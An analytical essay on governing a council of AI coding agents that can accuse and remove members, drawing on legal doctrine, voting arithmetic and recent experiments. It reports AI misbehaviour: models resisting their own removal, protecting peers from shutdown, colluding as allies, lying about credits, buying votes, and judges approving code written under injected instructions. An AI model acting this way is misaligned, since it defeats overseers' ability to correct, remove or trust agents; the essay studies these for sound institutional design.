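A vote threshold cannot replace a standard of proof, because the probability of guilt after a vote also depends on the probability before it. Suppose seven members vote independently, and each is right 70 percent of the time. Each vote against G multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.7 / 0.3, and each vote for G divides them by the same amount. If the probability of guilt was 5 percent before the vote, a five-to-two vote against G raises it to only 40 percent, and a six-to-one vote raises it to 78 percent, still below the 80 percent needed for removal. If a credible accusation had already raised the probability to 34 percent, a five-to-two vote raises it to 87 percent, which is enough for removal.

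These results depend on error rates that a council would have to measure. The company could plant known violations among honest work and count how often the checker catches them and how often it flags the honest work. It would need many honest cases, because a checker that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would often flag none in a sample of 50.

### The right of reply

G should be able to see the evidence and answer it. Lawyers call this principle *audi alteram partem*, or "hear the other side". Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, distinguish two reasons for it, fairness to the accused and accuracy, since a judge who has heard both sides is more likely to be right. Accuracy matters for a council of agents even if nobody believes that software is owed fairness. For example, G may know that A tested an outdated version of G's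 code, or that the tests ran on a different machine.

The accused agent, G, has a right to see the evidence as well as the charge, because it can't point out that its accuser, A, tested the wrong version without knowing which version A tested. If the council protects A by replacing its name with a pseudonym, G can't argue that A stands to gain from G's removal, so whoever knows A's identity should check whether it does. The council should also freeze the disputed code during the hearing, because agents sometimes damage correct work when they are falsely accused.

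A judge who listens can also be too easily persuaded. Suttle and Lillis took 15 appeal cases on which human judges had disagreed, had four language models write arguments for each side, and had 20 models, or versions of models with different settings, decide the cases. They assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The strongest advocate beat the weakest from 63 percent to more than 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. Giving the advocates the arguments from the original cases barely changed how much the judges favoured the stronger advocates, so presentation probably mattered as well as content.

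Those cases had no agreed answer, so a judge that followed the better argument wasn't necessarily wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 model judges on questions that did have one. The judges looked at an image, such as a chart or a medical scan, and decided whether a proposed answer was correct. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation.

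| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| An ordinary explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An explanation made judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, without clearly changing how well they could tell the two apart. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than an ordinary explanation. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" after seeing it without an explanation, they still accepted it 36 to 39 percent of the time once a plausible explanation was added. If the same holds for accusations, a fluent reply to an accusation would help both guilty and innocent members. The council would wrongly remove fewer members and keep more offenders, much as if it had unintentionally raised its standard of proof.

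The effect varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected slightly more wrong answers when the answers came with explanations, although an explanation did sway Luna on a second set of images. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the question themselves first, gave limited and inconsistent protection. The problem also occurs in mathematics. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 model judges gave inflated scores to wrong solutions that contained persuasive language.

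Pleas for sympathy seem less effective. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 models played jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a statement in which the defendant made excuses or expressed remorse. Depending on the model, 68 to 86 percent of verdicts stayed the same, and 15 of the 20 models became harsher on average, perhaps because jurors took a show of emotion as a sign of guilt. The jurors were also more lenient towards defendants with backgrounds like their own. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment can't show whether the statements made verdicts more or less accurate.

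The council can keep the right of reply and limit how much good writing sways the judges by asking G for facts it can check. If G says its tests ran on a second machine, a program can look for that machine's signed record and give the judges the result. The council should treat A's claims the same way, since an accusation can be as fluent as a defence.

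## When the accused sits on the council

So far, G has voted like any other member, but it could lose its seat if the council upholds A's charge. The usual remedy is recusal, which bars a member from deciding a case in which it has a stake. In a council of seven, though, each missing vote changes which outcomes the remaining members can reach.

### Why no one should judge their own case

Roman law held that nobody should be a judge in their own cause, a maxim often quoted as *nemo iudex in sua causa*. *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012) traces its use in English and American law. In the leading English precedent, Bonham's Case of 1610, a chartered college of physicians claimed the power to fine or imprison doctors who practised without a licence. Chief Justice Coke objected that this made the college's officers both judges and parties. The college also seems to have kept part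 of the fines.

The argument for the maxim goes back to Thomas Hobbes and James Madison, among others. Applied to G, it has four premises:

1. The verdict should depend on whether G broke the rule.
2. G is better off if the council clears it, whether or not it is guilty.
3. Such an interest tends to bias even an honest judge, and it can tempt a judge to lie.
4. Somebody without that interest can decide the case at a reasonable cost.

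If all four premises are true, G shouldn't vote on its own case. The second and third may not hold for software, because an agent may not care about keeping its seat, and agents in experiments haven't always voted to save themselves. But an agent trained to get its changes accepted has a reason to stay on the council. If G would vote to clear itself whatever the evidence, the others also learn nothing about its guilt from its vote.

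Hobbes adds an argument from fairness that applies even if G is perfectly impartial. If one party to a dispute may judge it, the other should have the same right, so a council that lets G vote has no good reason to exclude A.

Vermeule's reply mainly concerns the fourth premise. Sometimes every possible judge has a stake in the case. For example, when American federal judges sue over cuts to judicial pay, any federal judge who hears the case may gain from the result. The courts apply a "rule of necessity", under which the maxim disqualifies no one if it would disqualify every judge. Vermeule isn't convinced, because the courts could decline to hear such cases.

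Even where an impartial judge exists, impartiality can conflict with other goods. Local tennis tournaments let players call their own lines in the early rounds because referees cost too much. People with a stake in a case often know the most about it and work hardest on it. Legislatures expel their own members partly because an outside body with that power could control the legislature. Vermeule concludes that critics can't reject an institution just because it violates the maxim that no one should judge their own case. They also have to show that the conflict of interest is avoidable and worth avoiding.

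This reply is persuasive about the council as a whole. If the company divides a removed member's computing time among the rest, the other six members all gain by convicting G. The company isn't neutral either, since it may want to keep a productive agent. The company could remove the members' shared motive by leaving G's computing time unallocated, which is easier than finding a judge with no stake in the outcome.

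The reply is much weaker as a defence of G's own vote. The six other members can decide the case with no extra work, and they can learn what G knows from its answer to the charge. Vermeule himself mentions a norm that legislators don't vote on their own expulsion. The company should write down the same rule in advance. Otherwise G would have to rule on its own bias, as American federal judges do when a party asks them to step aside.

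### What recusal leaves in place

G has at least five ways to influence its own case. Taking away its vote removes only one of them.

| G's lever | How G could use it | What would limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vote | Vote to clear itself | Recusal |
| Voice | Sway the other members during deliberation | Let G answer the charge, then exclude it from the discussion |
| Evidence and agenda | Alter test records, or delay the vote while chairing the council | Suspend its access to the records and its role as chair |
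| Allies | Promise F a favour in return for its vote | Recuse F as well, or set a threshold that one ally can't block |
| Counter-accusation | Threaten to report A unless A withdraws the charge | Hear the two charges separately, and don't let A withdraw a charge once it has filed one |

What the accused member says in discussion may affect the outcome more than its vote, since one confident speaker can change several verdicts. Excluding the accused from the discussion also protects the other members from pressure, but it should still be able to respond to any new evidence.

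Allies are the hardest to handle because F may help G without any visible agreement. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect another model without being instructed to. An agreement between F and G might leave a message in the logs, but F could help out of sympathy without sending one.

### When an absent vote counts as a vote to clear

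The effect of recusal depends on how the council calculates its voting threshold. Suppose removal requires a two-thirds vote, G sits out, and F always votes to clear G. The other five members are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently.

Two-thirds of all seven members, rounded up, is five votes, so every member except F and G must vote to convict. The chance of that is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. It would be the same if G voted to clear itself, because under this rule recusal has the same effect as a vote against removal.

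A conviction needs four votes, which is two-thirds of the six members who vote. At least four of the five must therefore convict. The chance of that is 0.8^5 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2, or 74 percent. The table adds cases in which the council also recuses A or F.

| Members who sit out | Two-thirds of | Votes needed | Guilty G removed | Innocent G removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | All seven | 5 | 33% | 0.03% |
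| G | All seven | 5 | 33% | 0.03% |
| G | Those voting | 4 of 6 | 74% | 0.7% |
| A and G | Those voting | 4 of 5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| A, F and G | Those voting | 3 of 4 | 82% | 2.7% |

If the council counts only members who vote, the chance of removing a guilty G more than doubles, while an innocent G still has less than a 1 percent chance of losing its seat. Correlated errors would raise that risk.

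Recusing the accuser, A, but not G's ally, F, helps G. The council then needs four votes from the remaining five members, so if F votes to acquit, the other four must all convict. If the threshold still counted all seven members, removal would need all five votes, and F alone could block it.

The table treats A as an ordinary voter, although an accuser would probably vote to convict. If A always votes to convict and F always votes to clear, their votes cancel out. A conviction then needs votes from three of the other four members, as it would if the council had recused both A and F. Vermeule discusses this kind of balance in tennis, where each player makes the line calls on one side of the net. The balance is fragile there because players make more self-serving calls as the match nears its end. In the council, it fails as soon as one side has an extra partisan.

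### Accusations that take away votes

Suspending all of a member's voting rights as soon as somebody accuses it would give members a reason to accuse their opponents. Suppose A, B and C form a faction and accuse F and G, while D and E think both charges are false. If the accused lose all their votes, the faction wins each case by three to two. If each is barred only from its own case, F votes on G's case and G votes on F's, so both votes tie at three to three and both charges fail.

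Requiring a two-thirds majority doesn't make the broader suspension safe. Three votes out of five would fall short, but the faction could accuse E too and win by three to one. A single member could even accuse all six others and be the only one left to vote.

Barring members only from their own cases has a different weakness, since two guilty members can protect each other. Under Article 7 of the European Union's treaty, a member state that seriously breaches the union's values can lose its voting rights. As Welingelichte Kringen's *Eurocommissaris* explains in a report on Hungary, the accused state has no vote, but all the other member states must agree. One ally can therefore block the penalty.

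According to Euronews' *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (2026), EU institutions have opened the Article 7 procedure only twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. Until Poland's case closed in 2024, each country could veto sanctions against the other. Neither case reached the sanctions stage.

An ally that isn't accused can provide the same protection. In February 2026, Libertatea's *Asul din mâneca lui Orbán* reported that no measure against Hungary could pass while Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, supported his Hungarian counterpart, Viktor Orbán. Germany's foreign minister also opposed taking away Hungary's vote. Hungarian voters removed Orbán that April. In November, tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac* reported that the European Parliament was due to vote in December on ending the procedure against Hungary.

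When A, B and C vote to convict and F and G defend each other, the council can't tell from the ballots alone whether F and G are guilty or the victims of a faction, so it needs a rule that works acceptably in both cases. In the middle column below, A, B and C always vote to convict and the other members always vote to clear. In the last column, F and G are guilty and vote to clear each other whenever they can, while the other five members each vote correctly 80 percent of the time.

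| Voting rule | Faction of three accuses innocent F and G | Guilty G removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accused lose all votes, majority of the rest | Faction wins 3 to 2 | 94% |
| Accused sit out their own case, majority or two-thirds of the rest | Vote ties 3 to 3 and fails | 74% |
| Accused sit out their own case, unanimity of the rest | Fails | Never |
| Majority of a panel of three, drawn by lot from all but the accused | Faction controls half of all possible panels | 77% |

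The second rule is the best compromise of the four. Article 7 also bars a member only from its own case, so Article 7's main defect as a model for a council is that it requires unanimity. The second rule works less well if G has more allies. With two allies instead of one, all four of the remaining members would have to convict, and the chance of that is 41 percent. With three, the council could never remove G.

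The company could add a preliminary check, so that an accusation affects a member's other votes only if the check finds real evidence for it. If four members had to support this step, A, B and C alone couldn't disqualify their opponents. But honest members would have to recognise a good case twice, and a large bloc of offenders could stop it at the first vote. A program that checks for signed test records would be harder to block, but it would work only for charges that such records can support.

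Panels drawn by lot work better in a large community than on this council, where a faction of three is nearly half the members. A faction that size would lose a case before the full council but has a good chance of winning it before a panel drawn by lot.

Outside judges solve the counting problem because neither the faction nor the accused votes. They could be agents from another project or people at the company. But they know less about the code library, they cost more, and whoever appoints them gains power over the council. The company could limit these drawbacks by using outsiders only when a charge involves several members, or when fewer than four members have no stake in the case. It should set that threshold in advance, because otherwise each side would argue for the judges it expected to persuade.

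### Ballots that can't affect the voter's own fate

Recusal is fairly simple when the council is deciding a yes-or-no question about one member, but it stops working when the council has to choose among its members. Suppose the company cuts one seat, each member votes for another member to lose it, and the member with the most votes goes. If A and G have two votes each and only G has yet to vote, G can save itself by voting for A, even though it never votes on itself.

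Economists and computer scientists call a rule impartial if no member's ballot can affect whether the rule selects that member. Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, designed such rules for choosing one winner from a group of peers. Their partition method needs at least seven members, so it just fits the council. Here is how it could choose a chair:

1. The company splits the council into A, B, C and D on one side and E, F and G on the other. It makes D the default winner.
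2. Each member names any other member.
3. A member of the first group becomes a candidate if at least two of A, B and C name it. A member of the second group becomes a candidate if both of the others in its group name it.
4. A single candidate becomes chair. If there are two, the ballots of the other five members decide between them, with a fixed order to break ties. If there are none, D becomes chair.

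Under this rule, no member can improve its chances of winning through its own vote. If F and G both name E, E is a candidate whatever it writes on its ballot. E's vote can't create a rival within its group, because F and G have already backed E, and it doesn't count in the final comparison. D's ballot doesn't count in the third step, so D can't win by default by blocking the others.

The drawback is that D can become chair without a single nomination. Holzman and Moulin prove that no impartial rule that picks exactly one member can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that a member named by everyone else always wins. That may be tolerable for choosing a chair, but it is much worse for choosing whom to remove, because the council would sometimes have to expel a member that nobody named or keep one that all six others named.

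They also prove that a useful impartial rule has to take account of who cast each ballot, unlike an ordinary count of votes, which treats all ballots alike. The ballot therefore can't be fully anonymous.

Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Sum of Us*, reached a similar result for groups that select a fixed number of members. In their example, a variant of the television show *Survivor*, each member may name one other member it trusts or hand in a blank ballot, and the group must then remove exactly one member. They show that no impartial rule can guarantee, without using chance, even that the group keeps the only member anybody trusts.

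Their proof is short for seven members. Suppose the rule removes G when every ballot is blank. Now suppose G's ballot stays blank while each of the other six either names G or leaves its ballot blank, which gives 2^6, or 64, combinations. In the 63 where somebody names G, the rule must keep G and remove one of the others. But A's ballot can't affect whether A is removed, so the combinations in which A is removed come in pairs that differ only in A's ballot. Their number is even, and the same is true for B, C, D, E and F. These six even numbers would have to add up to 63, which is impossible because 63 is odd.

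A rule can avoid the impossibility by using chance. Alon and colleagues split the members into groups at random and count only the votes that cross from one group to another. *Optimal Impartial Selection*, by Fischer and Klimm, later gave a random rule whose winner has, on average, at least half as many nominations as the most-nominated member, which is the best any impartial rule can guarantee. A lottery might be acceptable for choosing a chair, but a member that lost its seat partly by chance would have a reasonable complaint.

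Another solution is to let the number of selected members vary, which Olckers and Walsh call crucial for designing impartial rules in their survey. Separate trials already do this, since the council can remove nobody or several members. No member's ballot counts in its own case. The company should therefore avoid rules such as "remove the worst member every month", which force members to compete for the remaining seats.

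Impartial rules protect against selfish members that act alone, but not against deals. F and G could still agree to support each other, even though neither one's ballot affects its own outcome. Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that also stops any two members from gaining by coordinating their ballots can do little better than choosing at random.

### When the judges are copies of the accused

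If F and G run on the same model, F may be judging its own case in some sense. Whether it has a stake depends partly on the penalty. Suspending G alone doesn't affect F's seat. But if the company would retire the whole model after a conviction, every copy has as much to lose as G.

F might also favour G's work without having anything to gain. The evidence for this bias is strongest when the same running agent acts and then judges. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions such as code changes. The models rated the same actions both right after taking them, in the same conversation, and in a new conversation.

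Models judged actions more leniently when they had just taken those actions themselves. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code written in response to a malicious instruction hidden in the files if they had just written it. They also became worse at telling working code from failing code. Their scores fell from 0.99 to between 0.89 and 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Giving models more room to reason didn't consistently help. Telling a model in a new conversation that the same model had written the code had little effect.

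By this measure, a copy of G with its own memory is a different party from G. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. Ten recent models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200, then scored the choices from 1 to 7. The shared list meant that no model could recognise its own writing style. Without labels, the models' preference for their own choices disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and left out two judges whose scores varied very little.

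When choices were labelled, all ten models again showed a preference, rating those labelled as their own higher than those labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. The average ratings were about 4.9 and 4.5. Khullar and colleagues found a much weaker effect from such statements, perhaps because they tested code, which can be right or wrong, whereas judging a set of story elements is mostly a matter of taste.

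Earlier experiments probably exaggerated how much models favour their own output. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the right solution, so it may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing a judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Judges often chose the other model's wrong answer too. Such uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference in four earlier sets of experiments, although about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

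Some judge models also give higher scores to models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports this tendency in Claude and GPT judges, but not in Llama or Mistral judges. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on a set of medical questions, while Llama judges again showed no strong preference. Bias was comparatively low on criteria that were easier to verify, which is another reason to write rules that a program can check.

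The size and even the direction of the bias vary between models. On one benchmark in *UDA* (2025), some models overrated their own answers by up to 90 percent compared with other judges, and others underrated theirs by up to 38 percent. Newer models may be improving. For its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether models scored a transcript differently when told that Claude had written it. Scores from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 changed by less than 0.2 points out of 10, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism.

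None of these experiments put an agent on trial, and preferring familiar answers isn't the same as being willing to acquit a guilty copy. The results still suggest some reasonable precautions. An agent that shares G's memory or conversation history should count as G and sit out. A copy with its own memory can vote if the penalty affects only G, preferably without knowing which model wrote the disputed code.

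Even an impartial copy may be a poor judge, because it tends to make the same mistakes. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a Qwen model correctly answered 66.5 percent of factual questions that came with misleading appeals to authority. A reviewer from the same family raised that to 74 percent. GPT-4o, a reviewer from another family, did better on three of the four kinds of misleading cue. These were older models, but the result supports including judges from other families whether or not G's copies sit out.

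Recusing every copy can leave too few judges. If four of the other six members run on G's model, and the charge could lead the company to retire that model, those four have a stake in the outcome, and recusing them leaves only two judges. If all six ran on it, the rule of necessity would let them all vote. An outside panel would be safer in either case, as long as its members don't run on G's model.

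## How AI agents have voted on removing members

So far, we have assumed that each member has a fixed chance of voting correctly. Real agents may also be more or less willing to vote for a removal depending on whom the ballot names, when the removal takes effect and what they stand to lose. In the most careful experiment on this, agents removed members because there wasn't enough food for everyone, not as the result of a trial, so the results are only indirect evidence about A's case against G.

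### A lake that can feed four

Gregory Rehm of Meta ran the fishery experiment in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven units of fish per round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and if these run out, it starves and leaves the game permanently. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity. A full lake of 100 units can supply 50 per round indefinitely, and the agents together need only 35.

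The lake keeps this capacity in one version of the game and has a smaller one in the other two. Under "duress", capacity falls to 65, so all five agents can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, it falls to 56, and a full lake supplies 28 units per round, exactly enough for four agents. The longer all five agents keep taking seven units each, the fewer the lake can feed. After one such round from a full lake, the remaining 21 units grow to 42, which can feed three agents. After a second, the lake holds 14 units and can feed one.

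Agents could respond by proposing laws, written as short programs. Software tested each law on a copy of the game, then showed voters a one-sentence summary and a preview of the immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". Laws passed by majority vote. An agent could still vote on a law that would remove it.

Rehm tested eight models, with five games per model in each version, and compared the results with those from games in which agents could talk but not make laws. All the agents in a game ran on the same model. A community counted as intact if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved. Deliberate removals didn't count against it, so a community could expel four of its five members and still count as intact.

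| Version | Intact without laws | Intact with laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

Even the gain under abundance is uncertain. If laws made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 3.5 percent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21 percent. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no intact communities to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one.

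### Laws that agents wrote and then rejected

The agents did think of removing members. Across the three versions, they put 2,171 valid laws to a vote and passed 531.

| Kind of law | Share of proposals | Share passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with a named member in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would take effect only later | 4.5% | 7.1% |

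Under fatal scarcity, 118 proposed laws had previews listing members to be removed. Of these, 91 would have removed at least two members, often including the law's author, and only one of the 91 passed. A single early removal would have been enough, although some of these proposals may have come too late for that. Members voted for a law 6 percent of the time when it would remove them and only 18 percent of the time when it would keep them. The one multi-member removal that passed removed four of the five agents, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. That community was the only one of the 40 to finish intact.

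Agents often wrote a removal law in general terms, then learned from a preview which agents it would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B went on to support its own proposal 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent, but 3 percent of the time when it named Qwen's own agent. Seven of the eight models showed the same tendency. A council that lets accused members vote should expect this bias, which is the usual reason for recusal.

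Rehm attributes much of the failure under fatal scarcity to these votes. He tested this by changing one feature of the game at a time.

| Change under fatal scarcity | Intact communities | How they managed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 of 40 | Removed members |
| One agent enacts laws without a vote | 6 of 40 | |
| Agents reason at length before proposing and voting | 11 of 40 | All removed members |
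| The community starts with a reserve of 100 units | 11 of 40 | Ten kept all five members |

Voting can't have been the only obstacle, because 34 of the 40 communities still failed when one agent ruled alone and every removal law it proposed took effect. The improvement over communities that voted could be due to chance. Rehm points out that these rulers enacted fewer laws than voters did, which may have held their communities back.

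The reserve makes it even harder to explain the failures as a simple voting problem. Five agents need seven units more per round than the shrunken lake can supply, so the reserve's 100 units would cover the gap for 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. The agents only had to pass a law to share out the reserve and keep their fishing within the lake's limits. Most communities failed anyway, and all 11 successes came from three of the eight models.

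The timing of the first removal also seems to have mattered. All seven communities that first removed a member in rounds 0 to 2 finished intact, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. This fits how the lake works, since one removal no longer helps much after two rounds of overfishing. But the numbers are small, and Rehm warns that communities able to agree early may have been healthier to begin with.

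### Naming the member

The laws in these games differed in many ways, so the votes on them can't show why agents rejected removals. Rehm therefore took one law from a game and had all eight models vote on altered copies of it. In one copy, the removal would happen immediately, and the preview named the agent to be removed. In another, it would happen in a later round, so the preview listed no effects. Agents approved the immediate removal 8 percent of the time and the later one 55 percent.

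Each removal law had a harmless counterpart that raised the same agent's catch limit instead. Approval was 52 points lower for laws that removed the agent immediately than for their counterparts, but only 8 points lower for laws that removed it later. Under fatal scarcity, laws that removed the agent later were as popular as their counterparts.

Approval depended more on whether the removal was immediate or delayed than on whether the agent to be removed was named. When the preview of an immediate removal said only that one agent would go, 15 percent of voters approved, compared with 9 percent when it gave a name. For a later removal, adding a line that named the agent to be removed lowered approval from 55 to 33 percent. Most of that drop came from agents that read their own name. Approval fell by 39 points when the line named the voter and by 5.5 points when it named another agent.

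Agents mostly understood what they were approving. In two-thirds of the votes on a later removal, the agents' written reasons mentioned the removal. Every Claude Haiku 4.5 voter that described the removal voted for it, while GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned it in 95 percent of its reasons and never voted for it. When voters read the law's full code instead of a summary, approval of the later removal fell from 74 to 35 percent. Approval of the matching harmless law fell by about as much, so reading the code seems to have made agents warier of the law in general, not of the removal in particular.

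Rehm presents this as evidence that the form of a choice matters more than agents' ethical beliefs. A more charitable reading is that a law delaying removal differs in substance, because the community can repeal it before it takes effect, or the lake may recover. An agent could sensibly support it as a precaution while opposing the immediate removal of Kate.

A council has to watch for general rules that would remove members without naming them. Suppose F proposes that the council automatically suspend any member whose changes break the library three times in a month. Nobody meets the condition today, so a preview of the rule's immediate effects would list no one, even if G already has two failures on its record. The company could have a program test each proposed rule against several possible futures and list the members the rule would remove in each.

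### What one sentence can change

In a second set of 5,760 ballots, Rehm kept the law fixed and changed what voters read alongside it. The law permanently removed one named agent, either the voter or a peer. Most ballots carried one of 11 short notes, and the rest had none.

Without a note, agents accepted their own removal 4 percent of the time under abundance, 8 percent under duress and 34 percent under fatal scarcity. One of the notes raised the rate under fatal scarcity, and another lowered it.

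| Note | Accepted own removal under fatal scarcity | Change in approval of removing a peer, all versions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34% | |
| Agents have a duty to the community | 91% | +6 points |
| Agents should act in their own interest | 2.5% | +13 points |

An agent's vote on its own removal is therefore weak evidence of any settled wish to stay or go. Whoever writes the ballot also has considerable power over the result. If A drafts the question about removing G, for example, A could influence the vote by adding a line about the good of the library. The company should fix the wording of removal ballots in advance and keep a record of everything each voter read.

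Approval of removing a peer fell by 28 points when agents read the note closest to a trial, which listed the requirements for removal as a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The law on the ballot met none of these conditions. Telling agents that the removed agent wouldn't survive lowered approval by only 10 points. The notes changed how agents voted but not whether they saw a problem, since agents recorded an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots whichever note they read.

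Rehm concludes that due process deters agents more than a peer's death does. But the two notes aren't quite comparable, because the due process note states a rule that the proposed law breaks, while the note about a peer's death only describes a consequence. The larger effect may therefore show that agents follow stated rules. That would still be useful to a council, since it suggests that members will refuse to convict if the ballot lists requirements that the case against G doesn't meet. Nobody has tested whether members become more willing to convict when a case meets every requirement.

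*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which Rehm cites, found that models will sabotage another model's shutdown when they lose nothing by doing so. In the fishery, however, agents' votes depended more on procedure and self-interest than on harm to a peer.

These findings come from groups of five agents in a single simulated fishery, and each set of controlled ballots used only one law. Rehm notes that secret ballots or a different voting threshold might change the outcome. More importantly, no agent in the fishery was guilty of anything. Voters had to decide whether a removal would do more good than harm, whereas the council has to decide whether G faked its tests. An agent that refuses to sacrifice an innocent peer might still vote readily to expel a proven cheat.

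### Voting a leader out of office

A group can also take power away from a member without expelling it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to the simulation on which Rehm's fishery is based. Four of the eight agents in each group stood for election in each of up to six rounds. The candidates' prompts gave them different attitudes, from altruistic to competitive, and each wrote a plan for managing the fish. The other four voted, and the candidate with the most votes led that round's discussion. A leader that lost the next election stayed in the group.

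The table gives the average results for GPT-4o when the prompts asked agents to be honest. "Prosocial" leaders cared about the group's catch as well as their own.

| Leader | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Groups that lasted all 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected each round | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
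| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Across 640 fishing simulations with three models, groups with elected leaders caught 55 percent more fish than leaderless groups and lasted more than twice as long. They also did better on average than groups with permanent leaders, although in the GPT-4o runs, groups with a good permanent leader did better than those that held elections. Elections helped mainly by keeping groups from getting stuck with a bad leader. Voters generally chose prosocial or altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes.

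The available candidates limited what voters could do. When the prompts allowed GPT-4o agents to deceive one another, 10 percent of groups survived with mostly self-interested candidates, compared with 100 percent when the candidates leaned towards altruism. But groups of 20 honest GPT-4.1 agents survived every time, even with the mostly self-interested candidates.

Elections may not explain the whole advantage over leaderless groups, because those groups contained no agents with altruistic or prosocial prompts. The leaders' power was also limited. Rehm points out that each agent still chose its own catch, so the vote didn't bind anyone. For the code library, the experiment mostly supports regular elections for positions such as chair or lead reviewer. The council could then replace G in such a position without proving that it deserves to lose its seat.

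### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much looser experiment than the fishery, where agents met only to fish and make laws. Its agents lived for 15 days in five simulated towns of ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy and died if it ran out. They could also punch one another, steal credits and set fire to buildings, though the rules prohibited all three.

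Any agent could propose a law, a new tool or the removal of a member. A proposal needed the support of 70 percent of all agents, and a separate system agent then carried out the decision.

| Town | Alive at the end | Punches, thefts and fires | Voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, with regular dissent |
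| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Most votes of any town, with the most dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about four days | 183 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | No votes |

Akkil and colleagues describe the Claude town's voting as a rubber stamp. On its first day, the town passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactivity and a system of trust scores, and it eventually added 32 articles to its constitution. But the 98 percent figure probably overstates how united the agents were. The proposer counted as a vote in favour, so a proposal passed automatically once six others supported it, and the remaining three agents never had to vote. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or just under six per proposal. All ten agents also ran on the same model, so their errors were probably correlated.

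The Claude town was the safest by crime count (Angelo, 2026, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*), but it also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 messages from a handful of episodes, agents said they were out of credits and about to shut down, although the town's accounts showed they had credits left. A council that judged members only by visible rule-breaking would have missed these lies.

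To find these lies, Akkil and colleagues had a language model screen every action, then checked its results against the records. The screening model often treated honest accusers as liars. In one case, an agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson. The records confirmed both charges, but the model had flagged the complaint as a fabrication. In the mixed town, the model flagged 28 messages as deceptive, and the records confirmed deception in only 12 of them.

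Agents also tried to buy votes but rarely succeeded. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers, but the researchers could confirm only two trades across all five towns. In one, the seller later returned the payment and publicly rejected the deal.

Successful votes didn't always take effect either. The mixed town approved the creation of a new agent, and the system marked the proposal as implemented, but the agent never appeared. Two of the existing agents published a letter of welcome, noting that a fourth agent would help the group withstand a faulty member.

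### The agent that voted for its own removal

In the best-known episode from these towns, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, according to *Emergence World*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company behind the study. The episode isn't in the paper. The town's government and Mira's relationships had broken down, and Mira wrote in its diary that the vote was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

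ThePrint, partly quoting The Guardian, adds that Mira and another agent, Flora, had called each other romantic partners and set fire to several buildings. Other agents were so concerned that they drafted an "agent removal act", and at least 70 percent voted to remove Mira. If this account is right, the episode resembles a disciplinary case more than anything in the fishery does, because the agents wrote the law in response to misconduct.

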